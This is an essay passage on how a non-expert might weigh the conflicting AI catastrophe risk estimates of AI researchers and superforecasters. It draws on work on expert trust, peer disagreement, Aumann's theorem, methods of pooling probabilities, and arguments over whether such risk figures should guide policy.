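Experts' interests are more useful for deciding whom to trust when only one side has something to gain. Goldman cites a study of published reports on cancer drugs, in which 38% of those funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A novice who knew only who had paid would be right to trust the non-profit-funded reports more. In the AI debate, people on both sides have something to gain from distorting their estimates, so their interests are a reason to be wary of everyone but little help in deciding whom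 to believe. Goldman adds that a bias shared by a whole field is especially hard for a novice to spot, because the colleagues who could confirm an expert's claim have the same bias.

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, because a claim that only experts can assess today may be easy for anyone to check later. Few people can calculate whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a particular day in 2130, but anyone in the city that day will be able to see whether it happens. Similarly, few outsiders could have judged in 2022 how good language models would become at mathematics, but anyone can now read their test scores. An AI catastrophe would also be obvious to everyone, but it would come too late to help outsiders decide whom to trust.

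Agreement among experts is the easiest evidence to misread. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand of them add nothing to the guru's own opinion, even if the guru is usually right. In general, if an expert X believes some claim H, the agreement of a second expert Y is further evidence for H only if:

P(Y believes H, if X believes H and H is true) > P(Y believes H, if X believes H and H is false)

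Suppose Y agrees with X 80% of the time when X is right and 40% of the time when X is wrong. Y's agreement then doubles the odds that X is right. If Y agrees 80% of the time in both cases, Y's agreement doesn't change the odds. If Y hears X's reasons, looks hard for flaws in them and ends up agreeing, that agreement is still some evidence that X is right.

Members of each crowd in the AI debate share sources, the experts partly through the effective altruism movement and the superforecasters through discussing forecasts with one another. Even slight dependence makes a crowd much less informative than its size suggests. If the errors of any two AI researchers had a correlation of only 0.1, averaging the forecasts of all 1,321 researchers from the 2023 survey would be about as precise as averaging those of ten independent researchers. With the same correlation, the 88 superforecasters of 2022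 would be equivalent to about nine independent forecasters, so the researchers would have almost no advantage in precision despite outnumbering them 15 to 1.

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, doubts that novices can apply Goldman's tests. Scientists have to rely on one another's work, so some dependence is healthy, and it takes an expert to tell how much is too much. Levy compares a novice who judges such things to a virologist who confidently pronounces on economics. He thinks people mostly use the tests to extend trust they already have. If he is right, whether someone sees agreement among AI safety researchers as confirmation or as groupthink will depend on whether they already trust those researchers.

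Levy also suspects that track records rarely help in a lasting dispute, because a clear record would already have ended it. This fits the AI debate quite well, since experts and superforecasters now largely agree about the pace of AI progress, which they can check against results. They still disagree about catastrophe, for which there are no results. But Levy's objection is strongest for novices who want to know which side is right. Rougher evidence is enough for a novice who only wants to avoid giving either side far too much weight.

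### Arguments that one can't fully judge

A novice can assess the experts' arguments herself, or she can watch them debate and see who answers objections better. Goldman suggests that if one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more. Levy replies that a well-prepared debater can give smooth answers without being right. Goldman's test wouldn't have settled much in the 2023 project, since both sides could describe each other's case and neither ran out of replies.

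An outsider who assesses the arguments herself should trust her reaction less if bad arguments easily fool her. Suppose she finds 90% of sound arguments convincing, but also 60% of unsound ones. If she starts out thinking an argument has a 50% chance of being sound, finding it convincing should raise that only to 60%. A specialist who is convinced by the same share of sound arguments but only 10% of unsound ones could raise it to 90%. Outsiders should therefore give their own judgement more weight on parts of the AI debate that need little technical knowledge, such as how governments have responded to past accidents, than on technical questions, such as how training shapes an AI system's goals.

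An outsider can also check whether an argument persuades people who are good at judging evidence. A superforecaster who had taken part in the 2022 tournament argued for this test in the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the 2023 project. If a long argument about the future fails to bring careful people with good records anywhere near your view, the commenter wrote, that is an "extremely strong signal" that the argument isn't good enough. The commenter added that complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that academic philosophy is full of arguments that convince their inventors and hardly anyone else. The commenter also thought the two sides' motives were unequal, because AI safety researchers may be among the most important people in history if they are right, whereas a superforecaster loses little by admitting that the risk is 2% and not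 0.1%.

Other commenters pointed out that the 2023 project's organisers had picked its superforecasters because they were sceptical. One added that several people on the concerned side had equally good or better records on short-range geopolitical questions. The first commenter answered that nobody had picked the 2022 tournament's superforecasters for scepticism, and they had hardly changed their views either. That is a fair reply, though the 2022 group had spent much less time on AI. The commenter also conceded that the signal would be weaker if the argument depended on technical knowledge that the superforecasters lacked.

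A more basic objection is that the sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments in general, so they might not have changed their minds however good this one was. Suppose a sound argument would persuade an open-minded forecaster 60% of the time and an unsound one would persuade her 10% of the time. If she isn't persuaded, an outsider who began at even odds should lower the chance that the argument is sound to 31%. But suppose another forecaster distrusts all such arguments, so that a sound one would persuade him 10% of the time and an unsound one 5%. If he isn't persuaded, the outsider should lower the chance only to 49%.

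The sceptics may still be right to distrust long arguments about the future. If most such arguments fail, an outsider should start with a low opinion of this one. But if she also treats the sceptics' reaction as further evidence against it, she counts the same consideration twice. Their reaction is separate evidence only to the extent that they found flaws in this particular argument.

### Should disagreement make people less sure?

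Philosophers have mostly studied disagreement from a participant's point of view. Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, describes two equally sharp-eyed people at the finish line of a close horse race. One thinks horse A won and the other thinks horse B did. Many people find it obvious that both should now suspend judgement, just as they would about the temperature if two equally reliable thermometers showed 68 and 72 degrees.

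The equal weight view says that whenever two equally well-informed and equally reliable people disagree, each should count the other's opinion as much as their own. *More hope for conciliationism* (2025) lists Adam Elga and David Christensen among the philosophers who argued early on that such disagreement should make people much less confident. One argument for equal weight is that favouring yourself leads to absurd results. If you and an equally reliable judge disagreed about who won each of many races, and you stayed 70% sure of your own verdict every time, you would eventually conclude that you were the better judge without ever having learned who won.

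Kelly rejects the equal weight view. If two people with the same evidence are 70% and slightly less than 70% sure of something, and each thinks the other's figure is also reasonable, it is hard to see why either has to change. He argues that a defender of equal weight could insist on a change only by holding that any body of evidence allows exactly one rational degree of confidence. Even Bayesians who put strict limits on reasonable starting estimates usually don't go that far. Kelly instead defends the total evidence view, which says that people should respond to everything they know, including the original evidence and the fact that others disagree. On this view, a forecaster who has assessed the evidence well may have good reason to stay close to her own figure.

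That is little help to an outsider who hasn't read the evidence carefully. The case for equal weight applies only to advisers she considers equally reliable. Otherwise she can weight them unequally, but she should try to set the weights before she hears their answers. If she marks a forecaster down for saying 20%, or for saying 0.1%, she is using her existing view to decide whom to learn from.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria* that people shouldn't defer to experts automatically. He recommends asking whether the experts on a given question have good reasons and opportunities to get it right. In one of his examples, he sided with economists who thought the Bank of Japan's policy was harming the economy, and he regards what happened after the bank changed course as support for their view. One success, chosen afterwards, is weak evidence for a general rule, and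 a crank could use the same rule to ignore everyone. But his question is a good one to ask about AI catastrophe, because neither experts nor superforecasters get feedback on such forecasts, and so neither group has earned automatic trust.

A famous theorem by Robert Aumann seems to imply that honest, rational people can't disagree. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains that, under the theorem, two people will have identical probabilities for an event if they start from the same probabilities before seeing any evidence, revise them by Bayes' theorem, and have common knowledge of each other's current estimates and rationality. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. The idea behind the proof is that I can learn something about your evidence from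 your estimate. If you keep your estimate after hearing mine, I learn that your evidence is stronger than I thought and have to take that into account, as you do if I keep mine.

The participants in the 2023 project ended up at 0.12% and 20%, so at least one of the theorem's conditions must have failed. Bostrom and colleagues consider identical starting probabilities the most doubtful assumption in practice, and it is very doubtful here because the two groups have different worldviews. Two people who start far apart can read all the evidence the same way and still end up far apart. Each may also doubt that the other's stated estimate is sincere, and nobody updates exactly as Bayes' rule requires. An outsider therefore can't use the theorem to conclude that one side is being irrational, or that the truth lies between them.

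### Two ways to combine the numbers

An outsider who trusts both sides somewhat can combine their probabilities into one forecast. The obvious method is to average them, which gives 1.7% for the 2022 medians for extinction from AI, 0.38% and 3%. The other common method is to take the geometric mean of the odds. The odds here are 0.0038 and 0.031, and the square root of their product is about 0.011, which converts back to a probability of 1.1%.

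The two results are close because the original estimates are fairly close. With the final medians from the 2023 project, 0.12% and 20%, the average is 10% and the geometric mean of odds gives 1.7%. The choice of method changes the answer by a factor of six, which is nearly as large as the gap between experts and superforecasters in 2022. The choice of weights matters as well:

| Weight on the more worried side | 0.38% and 3%: average | 0.38% and 3%: odds | 0.12% and 20%: average | 0.12% and 20%: odds |
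|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 5.1% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 1.7% | 1.1% | 10% | 1.7% |
| 75% | 2.3% | 1.8% | 15% | 6.2% |

Averaging makes sense if you think one side has roughly the right probability and you don't know which. If the true figure is equally likely to be 20% or 0.12%, your own probability has to be about 10%. The sceptic's exact figure hardly affects this average, which would still be about 10% if the sceptic said one in a million.

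The geometric mean of odds takes each forecast as a measure of how strongly the evidence points for or against the event, and finds the midpoint between the two. It suits cases where both people have seen much the same evidence and have made errors of judgement in opposite directions. It is much more sensitive to extreme answers than a simple average. If the sceptic said one in a million, the pooled figure would drop from 1.7% to 0.05%, and if the sceptic said exactly zero, it would be zero whatever anyone else thought. It should be used with caution here because few people can tell a 0.1% chance from a 0.0001% chance.

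Both methods always give an answer between the two forecasts, which would be wrong if the forecasters had separate evidence. Suppose two people both start at 0.1%. One finds a reason for concern that raises her estimate to 0.38%, and the other finds an unrelated reason that raises his to 3%. Someone who knew both reasons should estimate about 10.5%, well above either forecast. The AI debate is probably not like this, because the two sides have read many of the same arguments.

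The methods also differ in how they handle news. Suppose something happens that is ten times as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't. With the geometric mean, you get the same answer whether the two forecasters update before you pool their estimates or you update after pooling. In the 2023 example, that answer is 15%. With a plain average, updating first gives 36% and pooling first gives 53%. If you think one of the two forecasters has the true probability, 53% is right, because the news should also change how much you trust each of them. The more worried forecaster gave the event nearly three times the probability that the sceptic did, so she should now get more weight.

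### How much should the record on AI progress count?

An outsider can use the same reasoning to turn the 2022 tournament's results into weights. The experts gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters to the four AI results that surprised both groups. Dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' shows how much each result favours the experts: 2.3 to 1 for the MATH score, 3.5 to 1 for MMLU, 2.2 to 1 for QuALITY and 3.7 to 1 for gold at the Mathematical Olympiad.

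If the four results were independent, we could multiply these ratios, and they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. An outsider who started with no preference would then be over 98% sure that the experts were the better guides to AI progress. But the four results probably aren't independent. If they are effectively a single event, they count only once, and the evidence favours the experts by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. The outsider should then be 67–80% sure.

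The lower range is probably closer to the truth, and even that may be too high, because the Forecasting Research Institute highlighted these four questions for being surprising. The ratios also show only that the experts did better than the superforecasters. A forecaster who had given each of the four results an 80% chance would have beaten the experts by about 200 to 1.

All of this evidence is about AI progress, but the outsider wants to know about catastrophe. How much it should change her view of the risk depends on whether forecasting progress and estimating risk rely on the same judgement. Suppose she is 75% sure that the experts are better at forecasting progress, and thinks there is a one-in-five chance that whoever is better at that is also better at estimating the risk. If not, she would weight the two sides equally. Her weight on the experts' risk estimate should then be 0.2 ×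 75% + 0.8 × 50%, which is 55%. Her average of 0.38% and 3% would rise from 1.7% to 1.8%. Even if she accepted the full 65 to 1, it would rise only to about 2%. She would need a reason to think that predicting test scores and predicting catastrophes are much the same skill to justify a bigger change, and the tournament found no link between short-range accuracy and views on long-range risk.

### Trusting neither side

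Some people think an outsider should not use any of these numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster can justify a probability to a doubter only with past cases, a reliable theory, or a record of good judgement. For large asteroid strikes, astronomers can extrapolate the frequency from thousands of small impacts, and physicists can use theory to estimate how large an asteroid would have to be to ruin harvests worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable past cases or theory for AI, which leaves only the forecaster's record.

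They then argue that no practical record could reveal whether someone exaggerates very small risks. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never says less than 1%. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the two will differ on only about one event in a hundred. It would take roughly a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure of seeing the better forecaster come out ahead on the Brier score, partly because they differ so rarely. The logarithmic score, which punishes confident mistakes more heavily, would still require about a hundred million. A test made up entirely of rare events would need far fewer forecasts, but nobody has run one that would distinguish a 0.38% risk from a 3% risk.

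Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, and that a forecaster's hunch doesn't qualify. They doubt that officials understand the numbers, and suspect that experts turn vague fears into precise figures, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about technology because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for people whose figure was about a thousand times lower.

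Narayanan and Kapoor still rely on forecasts to some extent. They write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is a claim about the size of a risk they say nobody can estimate. A reader made this objection in a comment under the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor also advise governments to look for policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the same reader asked why those policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high. If someone insisted on using a number, Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer the superforecasters', because they think experts forecast worse than trained generalists. The evidence for that is weak when both groups' forecasts are combined in the same way.

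The philosopher Huw Price has the opposite worry, that people will dismiss a danger because it is uncertain. *Big bang, low bar* (Price 2024) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He gives the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that its rubber seals might fail in the cold. NASA's managers said they aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of losing a shuttle, while its engineers put the risk at around one in 100. That disagreement was larger than the one between the experts and superforecasters of 2022, and the engineers had no large body of statistics to rely on either. Price thinks rough and disputed probabilities are normal in risk management, and that people have to use them anyway because doing nothing is also a choice.

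Price thinks the acceptable risk of destroying humanity must be lower than the risk of a serious accident in commercial aviation, which is about one in every ten million flights. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is 38,000 times that accident rate, although a risk spread over most of a century isn't really comparable with the risk of a single flight.

Under this principle, anyone could demand action by describing a terrible enough disaster, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Price accepts this as a fair objection in general, but replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that those probabilities are guesses. Price's reply therefore works only if the people guessing know enough to make 0.38% or 3% more credible than one in a billion. That seems a modest assumption, given how many informed people on both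 sides, including superforecasters chosen for their scepticism, give estimates above one in a thousand.

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay puts the burden of proof on people who want to restrict AI, while Price's puts it on people who want to disregard the danger. Both can be right, because they mostly address different decisions. Research into AI risk and tests of new models cost little compared with the harm they might prevent, so even a low probability of harm is enough to justify them. Halting AI development would cost a great deal and could itself do harm, so it needs a stronger case.

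An outsider can therefore sometimes act without deciding whom to believe. The superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% both justify a precaution that is worth taking whenever the risk of extinction is above 0.1%, and neither justifies one that is worth taking only above 5%. Whom to believe matters for precautions whose threshold lies between the two estimates. If the threshold is about 1.5%, the decision would even depend on whether the outsider combines the estimates with an average or a geometric mean.
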